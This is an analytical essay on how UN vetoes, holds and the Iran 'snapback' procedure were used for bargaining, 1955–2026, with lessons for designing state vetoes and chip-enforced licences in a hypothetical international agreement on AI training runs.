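Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, preferred a single vote on the whole list. In *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations*, he explained that Chiang might find it easier not to use his veto if Mongolia were in the same resolution as countries he wanted to admit. To block Mongolia, he would then have had to block Italy and Spain too. The separate votes that the court had called for made it easier to veto one country alone.

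The Council voted on each country separately and then on the whole list. The Soviet Union had first proposed that the Assembly admit each country before the Council voted on the next, because it worried that it might let in the Western candidates and then see other members reject its own. It dropped the proposal when most of the Council preferred the simpler procedure.

On 13 December China vetoed Mongolia, the second name on the list. The Soviet Union then vetoed thirteen other countries on the list, along with South Korea and South Vietnam, which China had tried to add. That left only Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and the Council rejected the shortened list in the final vote.

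The next day the Soviet delegate withdrew most of his vetoes and offered to admit sixteen countries, leaving out Mongolia and Japan. The Council accepted, and the Assembly admitted all sixteen the same evening. The reversal is very clear evidence of a hidden motive, because the Soviet votes changed even though applicants such as Italy and Ireland were no more peace-loving than before.

The Soviet Union secured admission for its four European allies but blocked Japan so that it could trade Japan's admission for Mongolia's. The United States moved to add Japan to the sixteen applicants and won ten votes, but the Soviet Union vetoed the amendment. On 15 December it also vetoed a proposal to admit Japan the following year. It offered a resolution admitting Japan and Mongolia together and refused to let the Council vote on them separately. The other ten members all abstained.

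Japan joined the UN in December 1956, two months after it signed a declaration with the Soviet Union that restored diplomatic relations and included a Soviet promise to support Japan's application. The Soviet Union had let Japan in without getting Mongolia admitted in return, but it soon found another candidate to use as leverage.

### Mongolia for Mauritania, 1961

Mauritania became independent from France in 1960 and applied to join the UN. The Soviet Union tied Mauritania's application to Mongolia's. This time it had help from a group of former French territories in Africa that wanted Mauritania admitted and could also vote on who should hold China's seat.

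In the State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Posts* (1961), American officials expected that if Taipei vetoed Mongolia, Moscow would veto Mauritania, and the French-speaking African states would retaliate by voting against Taipei over China's UN seat. France was also threatening to veto Sierra Leone and Kuwait if Mauritania stayed out. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* covers a meeting between President Kennedy and Chiang's vice president. Kennedy told his guests, "You can't have everything," and Secretary of State Dean Rusk put the number of votes at risk at 10 to 15.

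At the same meeting, Taipei's ambassador to the UN said his government would rather use abstentions than a veto to keep Mauritania out. If enough members abstained, an applicant would fall short of the seven votes it needed without anyone formally refusing it.

The United States also used its own vote for an unrelated purpose. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to the Representative*, Rusk authorised Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, to abstain on Mongolia's admission or even vote for it if he needed the African states' support over China's seat. Under the 1948 opinion, gaining that support was not a proper reason to admit Mongolia or to refuse it.

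Chiang wrote to Kennedy that accepting Mongolia meant giving in to "international blackmail", but he gave in. The two sides still had to agree on which country came first, since the side that let the other's candidate through first would lose its leverage. In September the Council had decided to take Mauritania first, over Soviet objections. A month later, after private talks, its president proposed taking Mongolia first and asked members to indicate their positions on Mauritania at the same time, according to the United Nations' *The Admission of New Members and Related Matters*. On 25 October nine members voted for Mongolia, the United States abstained and China did not vote. The Council then recommended Mauritania, and the Assembly admitted both countries two days later.

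### Why the list bound nobody

Article 4 had two weaknesses: a member did not have to reveal its real reason for refusing an applicant, and no other body could override its vote. The dissenting judges worried most about hidden reasons, but the lack of an override did more damage in 1955. The Soviet Union kept Japan out that year even though everyone knew why and ten of the Council's eleven members opposed the linkage.

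After the court's opinion, governments respected the form of Article 4 but bargained much as before, though they might have bargained even more openly without the opinion. There is some evidence that it discouraged open linkage. The resolution of 1955 stated that the Council had considered the applications "separately", and France supported the draft for eighteen countries because it provided for a vote on each one. By 1961 the parties were arranging the order of voting in private. But the Soviet Union still obtained the admission of every country it had sought to trade for, and the Assembly refused even to mention the opinion when it endorsed the package.

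A rule limiting the grounds for vetoing an AI training run would need a body other than the vetoing state to decide whether a refusal was valid, with the power to let the run go ahead if it was not. The rule would also need grounds that outsiders can check, such as whether a run exceeds a size limit or uses a method missing from an approved list. Whether a model is "safe" is nearly as open to argument as whether a country is peace-loving.

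Even honest governments could have reached a deadlock under Article 4. The United States seems to have sincerely believed that Bulgaria and Hungary were not independent, and a vote on the merits alone might have kept them out for decades. The package let them in because governments could set that judgment aside in return for the admission of countries they favoured. If one state sincerely thought a rival's training run was dangerous, a similar trade would end the deadlock by letting a possibly dangerous run go ahead.

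## Contracts for Iraq, 1996 to 2003

In May 2002 the UN Security Council adopted the kind of safeguards that Article 4 lacked. Until then, any Council member could block a sale of civilian goods to Iraq for as long as it liked. Under the new rules, technical experts checked each sale against an agreed list of suspect goods, and the sale could go ahead if nobody objected by a deadline.

The Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A committee of all fifteen Council members, known as the 661 Committee after the resolution's number, administered the ban. The ban had no end date, so the United States or Britain could keep it in place indefinitely by vetoing any resolution to lift it.

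By the mid-1990s Iraq could not import enough food and medicine, so the Council created an exception called the Oil-for-Food programme. Iraq shipped the first oil under it in December 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a background report for the US Congress, buyers paid for the oil into an account that the UN controlled, and Iraq could spend most of the money on civilian goods from suppliers it chose. Each supplier's government sent the contract to the UN, and at first the 661 Committee had to approve it before the supplier could ship anything.

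### Holds without a time limit

The Committee worked by consensus, so one member could stop a contract by placing a "hold" on it. Members usually did so because the contract lacked technical details or the goods were "dual-use", meaning they had military as well as civilian uses. The member placing the hold faced no deadline for deciding, and MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002) notes that a member could delay a contract indefinitely.

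Contracts on hold were worth about $3.7 billion in May 2001, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The latest holds included locomotives, radio transmitters, water pumps and a $147 million electricity contract. By late June 2002, 2,202 contracts worth more than $5.4 billion were on hold, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003). CBS News reported that the United States had placed about 90 per cent of the holds and Britain the rest.

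The security concern was real. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. While they were away, the UN staff who checked how Iraq used its imports had no training in weapons inspection. The United States also pointed out that it had approved 90 per cent of all contracts.

Critics replied that many holds had little to do with weapons. The best-known account is *Cool War* (2003), a fierce attack on the sanctions by the American academic Joy Gordon, who obtained confidential UN documents from sources she did not name. She describes holds on water tankers that the United States thought Iraq might use to carry chemical weapons, although the UN's own weapons experts did not object to the tankers. In another case, the United States blocked a half-million-dollar contract for medical equipment in February 2000. After the supplier had spent two years answering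 questions, the United States gave a different reason for the hold and kept it in place. Some delays came from a shortage of staff. In April 2000 the United States released $275 million of contracts after assigning more people to read them.

Figures in the United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002) support the complaint about delay. In March 2002, there were 658 contracts, worth almost $2 billion, on which the member that had placed the hold had still not decided more than sixty days after the supplier answered the questions. For another 252 contracts, worth $499 million, the supplier had not answered.

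A hold could also do more damage than the value of the held goods suggests. Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, complained that major items for a project sat in storage because the Committee had not approved the trucks, according to a report carried by the Global Policy Forum. Gordon gives the example of Iraq being allowed to buy a sewage plant but not the generator needed to run it. A state with a training veto could likewise approve a rival's training run but hold up one component that the data centre needed.

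The Committee met in private, and the UN did not publish which country had blocked a contract. In early 2001 the United States had holds on $280 million of medical supplies, including vaccines for children, arguing that Iraq might turn the weakened germs in the vaccines into weapons. Other Council members and UN health agencies objected without success. The United States lifted these holds in March 2001, after the Washington Post and Reuters reported them.

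### Releasing contracts to win votes

By early 2001 the sanctions were losing support. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate that March that the UN part of Iraq policy "was falling apart". The United States and Britain proposed what they called smart sanctions, under which most civilian goods would flow freely, the Committee would review only a list of dual-use goods, and Iraq's neighbours would help stop smuggling. The plan needed the Council's approval, so China, France or Russia could veto it. Companies from all three countries had business with Iraq, and the United States could release their contracts whenever it chose.

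On 1 June 2001 Russia dropped its objection to a one-month extension of Oil-for-Food, which gave the two sponsors time to negotiate. Hours later the United States announced that it would release a large group of contracts. Press reports valued them at $800 million, with more than $200 million going to companies from Russia, China, France and Tunisia, all members of the Council. UN News' *Iraq* (2001) gives an official figure of 410 contracts worth $703.5 million.

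Later that month the United States released more than $80 million of Chinese contracts, according to *Trade Deal Won Chinese Support of U.S. Policy on Iraq* (Lynch, 2001), a Washington Post report based on diplomats' accounts and internal UN records. The United States told the UN about nine of the contracts, worth nearly $60 million, on 28 June, and announced the next day that China had agreed to the list of dual-use goods. China's deputy ambassador said that the United States had "promised to take care of some of our concerns".

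The largest of these contracts was a $28 million sale of mobile telephone equipment by Huawei. Earlier that year, Pentagon officials had accused it of laying fibre-optic cable for Iraq's air defences, which China denied. US officials said their experts had thoroughly assessed the risk of the new sale before approving it.

Russia was harder to persuade, and in early July its threat of a veto ended the first attempt at reform. (Gordon writes that Russia cast the veto, but reports from the time mention only a threat.) Iraq had also sought Russia's vote, and its deputy oil minister promised Russian companies more contracts as a reward for opposing the plan, according to the Associated Press' *Iraq Promises Oil Contracts in Exchange* (2001). Lynch reported in *Russia is Top Iraqi Importer* (2002) that by January 2002 Russian companies had signed contracts worth more than $4 billion under the programme,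 and that the United States was blocking about $900 million of them. A senior US official said Washington had cleared Russian contracts worth over $200 million while it was seeking Moscow's support. A Council diplomat expected the Americans to reward Russia for accepting the list and the Iraqis to punish it.

Russia accepted the list after talks in Moscow in late March 2002. A Russian official said the agreement would free $740 million of Russian contracts, according to *Iraq sanctions reform* (2002), an account by the British group Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq that quotes the press coverage. A diplomat told the Financial Times that this was the "boldest move yet" in using holds to win agreement. John Wolf, the chief American negotiator, insisted that the holds had been "apolitical and necessary to prevent any military exports".

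Sources differ on the size and timing of the Russian release. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Sanctions Proposal on Iraq Gets a Boost* reports that both governments spoke of unblocking more than $700 million of the $860 million on hold. MERIP, a journal on the Middle East, mentions only $200 million in late March. PBS (2002) reported in mid-May that diplomats still expected the new rules to free over $700 million. Russia may therefore have received a promise in March and most of the contracts later.

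There is little doubt that the United States released the contracts and hoped this would win support. American officials said so, although one denied any "quid pro quo" with China. They argued that the releases showed Washington was serious about letting civilian goods through. That is a reasonable explanation of the June announcement, since most of the money went to contracts from countries outside the Council. It explains less well why the United States released a group of Chinese contracts the day before announcing China's agreement, or why one of them belonged to Huawei.

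Gordon also reports that after Russia blocked the plan in 2001, the United States placed holds on nearly every Russian contract with Iraq. If true, this would be strong evidence of a political motive, because blocking the plan did not make Russian goods more dangerous. But Russian sales to Iraq were growing quickly and holds on all countries' contracts were rising, so some of the holds on Russian contracts would probably have happened anyway. *US criticised over Iraq relief contracts* (Hoyos, 2002) reports that the UN complained in January 2002 of an "unprecedented surge" in holds.

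It is less clear that the contracts changed Russia's vote. Relations between Russia and the United States had improved after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In Baker (2002), *US and Russia*, one Moscow analyst suggests that Russia hoped concessions on sanctions would delay an American attack on Iraq. Another suggests that Russia wanted any new Iraqi government to honour Iraq's obligations to Russia.

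The United States probably placed many of these holds for security reasons and only later found them useful in bargaining, as it did with its export controls on the H20 chip. A state that could delay a rival's training runs without a deadline would build up a similar stock of blocked applications. It could release some whenever it needed a favour, without making a threat.

### From permitted goods to suspect goods

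The Council first tried to limit holds by listing safe goods. In resolution 1284, adopted in December 1999, it told the Committee to list items that the UN could approve without asking the Committee. The first lists, in March 2000, covered food, educational goods, and medical and farming supplies. Water and sanitation supplies followed in August 2000, housing materials in February 2001, and electricity supplies in May 2001.

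The value of goods on hold kept rising because anything not on these lists still needed the Committee's approval. The members that placed most of the holds also had to agree to every addition to the lists. Resolution 1284 had also removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales, so Iraq could order more goods, and more complicated ones.

Resolution 1409, which the Council passed unanimously on 14 May 2002, took the opposite approach and listed suspect goods. Anything that was neither military nor on the new Goods Review List could go to Iraq without the Committee's consent. The list ran to hundreds of pages. An early version in the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2001) is quite exact. It includes, for example, fibre-optic cables more than five metres long and low-bed trailers at least three metres wide that could carry more than thirty tonnes. An outsider could check whether a trailer met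 that description, but could not check a phrase like "peace-loving" in the same way.

The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq, Extends ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002) sets out the new procedure:

1. The supplier's government sent an application to the Office of the Iraq Programme, which ran Oil-for-Food. The office had ten working days to check and register it.
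2. Experts from the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq, called UNMOVIC, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency then had ten working days to look for military or listed goods. If they took no action, the application counted as approved.
3. If they found no such goods, the supplier could ship. If they found military goods, they refused the application and explained why. If they found a listed item, the supplier's government had ten working days to send new technical information and ask them to look again. The other goods in the contract could go ahead.
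4. A listed item went to the 661 Committee, which had ten working days to approve it, attach conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. Silence again counted as approval.
5. If the Committee refused, it had to give an explanation. The supplier's government had thirty working days to appeal with new information, and the Committee had to give a final answer within five.

An ordinary contract could therefore clear in four weeks, and a listed item in about eight, if nobody asked a question. The Committee still followed its existing procedures for listed items, so one member could apparently still block them. But the Committee had to act by a deadline, and it could no longer stop a whole contract because of one part.

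The United States gave up much of its power over individual contracts to save the sanctions as a whole. It was taking the blame for hardship in Iraq, and the Council had to renew Oil-for-Food about every six months, which gave Russia regular chances to demand changes. By 2002 the Bush administration was also more interested in removing Saddam Hussein than in sanctions. A state with a training veto would probably accept default approval only if it, too, feared losing the agreement.

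### What happened to the backlog

The Office of the Iraq Programme also had to deal with the contracts already on hold. It sent back those with goods on older UN lists of weapons-related items, and the suppliers could apply again. The experts reassessed the other 1,860, worth about $4.7 billion, under the new rules.

By September 2002 the UN had approved only 196 of the old contracts, worth $220 million, according to a UN update. By the end of the year it had approved 969, worth more than $1.6 billion, because the experts had found nothing in them that was on the list. These included contracts for medicines, water-treatment equipment, generators and pumps. The experts had found listed goods in only 119 of the old contracts and still had questions about 753 others, worth almost $2.6 billion.

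When the experts reached a conclusion, they cleared about eight contracts for every one that contained listed goods. This suggests that most holds went well beyond the risks the Council could agree on. It doesn't prove that the goods were harmless, because Russia had bargained over what went on the list, and the unresolved contracts were larger on average than the cleared ones.

The UN processed 4,563 applications, old and new, under the new rules in 2002. About 4 per cent contained listed goods, mostly heavy vehicles. By the end of the year the Committee had decided 74 of these cases and turned down 53. It remained strict about listed goods, but it now reviewed only a small fraction of the trade.

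Later in 2002 the experts proposed 5,991 items that the Office of the Iraq Programme could approve by itself, and the Committee accepted all but 103. By the end of the year the office had approved 198 applications this way, mostly for food and health supplies.

### Delay by asking questions

Most of the contracts still held up lacked information the experts needed. Besides the 753 old contracts, the experts wanted more details about 265 applications from 2002, worth $870 million. Approval now depended on the supplier satisfying the experts rather than on a government lifting its hold.

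A reviewer's silence counted as approval, but a request for information suspended the review deadline. If the supplier did not answer within 90 days, the application became inactive, and after another 90 days it lapsed. Once the supplier answered, the experts had ten new working days to evaluate the response. The procedure set no limit on the number of requests, so in principle a reviewer could keep a case open by repeatedly asking questions, much as China's merger regulator later did by restarting its deadlines.

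For listed goods, any one member of the Committee could similarly ask for more information, and the Committee had twenty working days to decide once the answer came. Under the old rules a member could receive an answer and then do nothing, as had happened with those 658 contracts in March 2002. A member now had to refuse, ask another question or let the goods through.

Nothing suggests that the experts were trying to win concessions. Sevan said that suppliers often drew up contracts too quickly and left out necessary details. A careful reviewer who is running out of time has good reason to ask another question, because otherwise the goods would be approved without a proper check. A rival reviewing a training run could use the same excuse to ask for things that a developer would hate to hand over, such as its training code. If the developer refused, its application would lapse.

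### The risk of approving too much

Critics in Washington thought the reform would make Iraq more dangerous. Benjamin Gilman, who chaired a hearing on Iraq in October 2001, predicted that smart sanctions would help Saddam Hussein escape his containment (House Committee on International Relations, *U.S. Policy Toward Iraq*, 2001). But after the vote in May 2002, Negroponte, the American ambassador, told reporters that the controls would work better because they concentrated on goods that could contribute to weapons, according to RFE/RL.

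In March 2002 the United States told the Committee that Iraq had diverted trucks from the programme to its army. Iraq denied it, and the Committee could not agree on a response. An expert can tell from a contract how much a truck carries, but not who will use it, so default approval is safer when somebody can check how the goods are used. Chlorine, for example, can serve as a chemical weapon, but Iraq needed it to purify water. The UN tracked every canister from the contract to the disposal of the empty container, and deliveries continued regularly.

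Strict review of contracts also had less effect than it appeared to, because Iraq had other sources of money and goods. Iraq earned about $11 billion by selling oil outside the programme between 1990 and 2003, according to an inquiry cited by the Congressional Research Service. It used some of its illicit income to buy banned military supplies, and the 661 Committee never saw those purchases. Reviewers of AI training would similarly see only the runs that developers declared.

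Other critics thought the new rules were still too strict. Some UN diplomats called the Goods Review List the "Goods Rejection List", and Gordon argued that it let the United States keep blocking goods in the Council's name. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq thought the change might make holds less political, but only if the weapons experts remained independent when Committee members disagreed with them. The Committee's members did not choose the experts case by case, and the rules called for experts from as many regions as possible. Two powers making an AI agreement would have trouble finding reviewers they both trusted.

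In December 2002, as it prepared for war, the United States also asked for additions to the list, saying Iraq could use the items against an American attack. The Council promised on 4 December to add certain items within thirty days, and on 30 December it added 36. Russia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002). The revised rules also set normal consumption levels for certain medicines and chemicals, and larger orders went to the Committee, as the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Compendium of Procedures for the Processing of Applications under Resolution 986 (1996)* explains.

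To stop a new kind of purchase, the United States now had to persuade the Council to change the list instead of just placing a hold. This made abuse harder but would also have slowed the US response to a real danger. The new rules operated for only about eight months before the UN suspended the programme, just before the invasion of March 2003. That was too short a time to show whether they let dangerous goods through.

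Both problems would be worse in an AI agreement. Training methods change much faster than trailers do, and if the agreement were between two states, either could block an addition to the list. The UN could at least watch a suspicious truck after it arrived in Iraq. If a dangerous training run went ahead because reviewers missed a deadline, inspectors might still stop it partway through, but once the developer had finished the model and copied it, they could not be sure of recovering every copy.

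## The Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 to 2025

In March 2022 diplomats in Vienna had almost finished a text to revive the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Russia, whose consent they needed, then asked for protection from the sanctions imposed over its invasion of Ukraine. The 2015 agreement came with a rule to stop any country, including Russia, from blocking the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Britain, France and Germany used that rule to restore the sanctions in 2025, but Russia, China and Iran refused to accept the result.

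Iran made the agreement, formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although Iran was complying, and restored American sanctions. Iran began breaking the limits in 2019. The Vienna talks aimed to bring both countries back to the agreement.

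### Russia's demand in March 2022

On 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow wanted written guarantees from the American secretary of state or someone more senior that the new sanctions would not harm Russia's trade, investment or "military-technical cooperation" with Iran (The Moscow Times, 2022). The guarantees would have covered arms sales and almost any other business between Russia and Iran.

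Western governments called the demand unacceptable, and Washington said it would not give the guarantee, as The National's *Russia says it has written guarantees on Iran nuclear deal* (2022) reported. On 11 March Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, announced a pause in the talks. He said a final text was "essentially ready and on the table", according to MEES, an energy newsletter.

Four days later Lavrov announced that Russia had received written guarantees in the draft agreement, but these protected only the projects that the nuclear agreement provided for. Axios' *Lavrov says Russia received "written guarantees" over Iran deal* (2022) suggested that he was backing away from the wider demand. The United States had little reason to refuse the narrower one, since the nuclear agreement relied on Russian work in Iran and could hardly succeed if American sanctions punished Russia for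 doing it.

The demand had lasted ten days, but its withdrawal did not produce a deal. Takeyh noted in *Ukraine crisis could sideline Iran nuclear deal* that European negotiators mainly blamed Russia for the delay, while Iranian officials blamed the American refusal to lift sanctions. On 15 March Iran's foreign minister, standing beside Lavrov, denied any link between Ukraine and the talks. Nada recorded for the Iran Primer, a reference website, that he then wrote that the ball was in the American court "more than ever". The United States and Iran never agreed on the remaining points, so Russia's guarantees stayed in a draft.

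Russia made its demand after the others had worked out their concessions to each other, which is a good moment for hold-up. But nobody had yet built anything that depended on the revived agreement, and a Russian refusal would have hurt Russia's friend Iran, which wanted the sanctions relief, at least as much as it hurt the United States. This probably helps to explain why Lavrov settled so quickly for so little. A state that vetoed a rival's AI training run would have less reason to worry about hurting its friends, unless they rented the rival's data centres.

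### How resolution 2231 reversed the veto

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, most of them imposing or extending sanctions. The 2015 agreement required the Council to end those sanctions. If Iran then cheated, the Council would normally have needed a new resolution to restore them, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. The United States and the Europeans did not want to give up sanctions that they might be unable to restore.

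They also had to persuade two governments that disliked automatic penalties, as The Moscow Times (2015) noted during the talks. The solution went into resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Diplomats called it "snapback", and it had three steps:

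1. Any of the six governments that had negotiated with Iran could notify the Council of something it believed to be "significant non-performance" of the agreement.
2. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If that resolution passed, nothing changed. If it failed, or if the Council did not vote, all the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

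The Council was therefore voting on the opposite of its usual question. In a *reversed veto* like this one, an outcome happens unless members vote to prevent it, so a veto allows it.

| | Ordinary vote to impose sanctions | Vote under resolution 2231 after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Russia or China vetoes | Sanctions stay off | Sanctions return |
| Britain, France or the United States vetoes | Sanctions stay off | Sanctions return |
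| The Council does nothing | Sanctions stay off | Sanctions return |

A permanent member that was still in the agreement could bring the sanctions back alone, by making a complaint and then vetoing the resolution that would have kept them lifted. Germany could complain but had no veto, so it needed another member to veto the resolution or too few members to vote for it. The Iraq rules of 2002 had applied a default to single sales, which went through if nobody objected in time, but resolution 2231 applied one to a whole body of sanctions.

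In *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), the legal scholar Jean Galbraith calls such a clause a "trigger termination" because it lets someone other than the Council end part of a resolution. The Council had occasionally given this power to the Secretary-General, under fairly precise conditions. In 1999, for example, it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once he reported that the group had handed over Osama bin Laden. Resolution 2231 appears to be the first to give the power to individual states, and the complaining state only had to *believe* that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. Galbraith thinks this protected Iran against arbitrary complaints "with little room to spare". For most future resolutions she prefers a higher threshold, such as requiring two permanent members to act together.

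Russia and China gave up their power to protect Iran from these sanctions but kept their ordinary veto over anything harsher. The concession was due to expire on 18 October 2025. If nobody had used the procedure by then, the sanctions would end for good and the Council would close its file on Iran's nuclear programme.

Ten years later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the snapback clause a "legal trap" and said it was largely the creation of Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister in 2015. He said Russia had been surprised but had simply watched as Zarif and the American secretary of state, John Kerry, agreed on it (NIAC, *Zarif and Lavrov*). Zarif replied that the clause had replaced a much worse proposal by Russia and France, according to Iran International. He also said he had disliked an American plan, described by the Saudi newspaper Okaz, to suspend the sanctions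 for six months at a time. Each suspension would have renewed automatically unless two Security Council members asked for a vote. Both men had good reason to blame someone else by October 2025, but Russia had a veto in 2015 and voted in favour.

The reversed veto moved the opportunity for hold-up from the states that might protect Iran to the states that might complain. A company that invested in Iran after 2015 depended on six governments not to complain, and Galbraith notes that the power to complain also gives a state bargaining power while an agreement is in force. Nothing in the procedure would have stopped one of the six from quietly asking Iran for an unrelated favour.

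### An invalid complaint and a valid one

The United States tried the procedure first. In August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, the Trump administration said it was restoring the UN sanctions. Crisis Group's *A diplomatic breakdown over “snapback” tests the UN* (2020) describes how almost the whole Council rejected the attempt. The Council's president said that the United States could not bring a complaint because it was no longer a participant, and other governments acted as though the sanctions had not been restored.

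By the summer of 2025 the Europeans had a much stronger case. Iran had far exceeded the agreement's limits on its nuclear work. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June, Iran suspended cooperation with the UN's nuclear inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was, a short technical step from weapons grade.

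The Europeans' right to complain was also about to expire. On 8 August they offered to extend it by six months if Iran resumed negotiations and dealt with the most urgent concerns about its nuclear programme. They notified the Council on 28 August and repeated the offer. Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, an interview with Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, explains that acting might provoke Iran into leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that if they waited beyond October, Russia or China could veto any new sanctions in the ordinary way. The holder of a right to object that ends on a fixed date is under pressure to use it before then, even if more time for talks would be better.

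Russia called the European terms blackmail. The terms did put pressure on Iran, but they all concerned its nuclear programme, unlike Russia's own demand in 2022. Russia and China argued that Iran had already moved towards meeting the terms by signing an agreement with the inspectors in Cairo on 9 September. France answered that Iran had still not restored cooperation or shown where the enriched uranium was.

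The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes and got four, so it would have failed even without the American, British and French votes against it. But the rule still decided the outcome, because in an ordinary vote to impose sanctions, the nine votes against relief would have been just enough to pass the resolution, and Russia or China could then have vetoed it.

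On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, to give talks more time. The proposal failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned the next evening. They included an arms embargo, a freeze on certain Iranian assets abroad, restrictions on ballistic missiles and a ban on enriching uranium. Davenport had expected little economic effect, because American sanctions had already ended most foreign business with Iran.

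### The losing side's refusal

Before the sanctions returned, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions null and void. When resolution 2231 reached its original end date on 18 October 2025, Iran, Russia and China treated it as expired and the sanctions as permanently lifted.

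Their main legal argument was that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by breaking the agreement themselves. Iran's Foreign Ministry added that the Europeans had skipped the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, and compared their complaint to the American attempt of 2020. The Europeans said they had started that procedure in January 2020, according to a report by the United Nations (2025). The resolution's wording also supported them, because it asked for a notification from a participant that believed Iran was at fault, and the Europeans, unlike the United States, had never left the agreement.

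The return of the sanctions also revived a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee them and a panel of independent experts to report violations. Both needed decisions that the reversed veto did not cover. The committee works by consensus, so Russia and China could block it by refusing to agree. According to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, in April 2026 they apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the UN staff's candidates for the panel.

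The dispute spread to committees that had nothing to do with Iran. Council members usually agree on the chairs of all their committees as one package. Russia and China would not accept a package that included the Iran committee, and the United States, Britain, France and others insisted on including it. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that the Council had never gone so long without chairs since it began recording the appointments in this way in 1979. The Council's presidents, who change every month, handled only the most urgent work for the committees on Libya, Haiti, South Sudan and other countries. Some members apparently wanted it that way, because the two sides would be under less pressure to settle if the committees worked normally.

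Colombia proposed appointing the chair of the Iran committee separately. The Western permanent members had long opposed this but now agreed. Russia and China apparently disliked the plan because the committee would have had to meet, implying that it existed. In August the ten elected members and five incoming ones called the delay "unprecedented", as The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported.

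The same appointments had already provided a smaller example of how the power to block even a minor post can be useful in an unrelated quarrel. Late in 2025 the United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the committee on Haiti because of tensions between President Trump and Colombia's president. Colombia gave up the bid to help the others agree.

In September 2026 the United States asked the Council to renew the experts' mandate, which was due to expire on the 26th. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal. The panel had never started work, because the Council could not agree on its members (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The sanctions themselves have no end date and remain in force (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts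 to keep monitoring*, 2026). France and its allies might set up their own monitoring team, as Western and other governments did after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

It is hard to tell how far states are ignoring the sanctions, partly because there are no experts to report on it. The United States accused Russia of giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the arms embargo, according to an editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster. *Snapback*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicted that Russian and Chinese refusal would encourage Iran's other trading partners to disregard the sanctions too.

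The sanctions did not restore inspections either. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a much larger war, and in September the inspectors still could not account for the uranium. The war makes it impossible to say what the sanctions alone would have achieved.

The restored UN sanctions have, however, made a settlement harder to carry out. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that promised to end all sanctions on Iran, including the UN's, under a final deal. *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that the United States needs other Security Council members to consent to lifting the UN sanctions. The 2015 procedure prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, but lifting them now takes an ordinary resolution, so Britain or France could veto a central part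 of a bargain that neither of them signed.

### If chips carried out the decision

Davenport warned before the sanctions returned that the Council "has little leverage to compel states to implement resolutions". The Council depends on governments to stop their own companies and armed forces from trading with Iran. A government that considers the restored sanctions void can keep trading, and usually faces nothing worse than criticism or sanctions from other states.

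An AI agreement enforced through licensed chips would not depend on the losing government in this way. Suppose a complaint ended the licences for a training run after thirty days unless both powers signed an extension. Without one, the chips would stop on the thirty-first day, even if the training state's foreign minister declared the licences still valid.

The same certainty would make a bad complaint much more dangerous. In 2020 the United States made a complaint that nearly every other member thought invalid, and they protected Iran by ignoring it. A chip can check whether a message has the right signature, but it can't determine whether the sender has left the agreement or is complaining in bad faith. With locked chips, the American complaint might have taken effect before anyone settled whether it was valid. A person or body trusted by both governments would have to examine each complaint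 before it could affect a licence.

A reversed veto could also favour the training state. The agreement might say that a run goes ahead after thirty days unless both powers vote to stop it. The vetoing state might then be the one to reject the outcome, and the chip's design would matter even more. If the chip needed that state's signature on every licence, the state could break the rule by not signing. The training state would be legally entitled to train but unable to, much as the Council's majority was entitled to a panel of experts and never got one.

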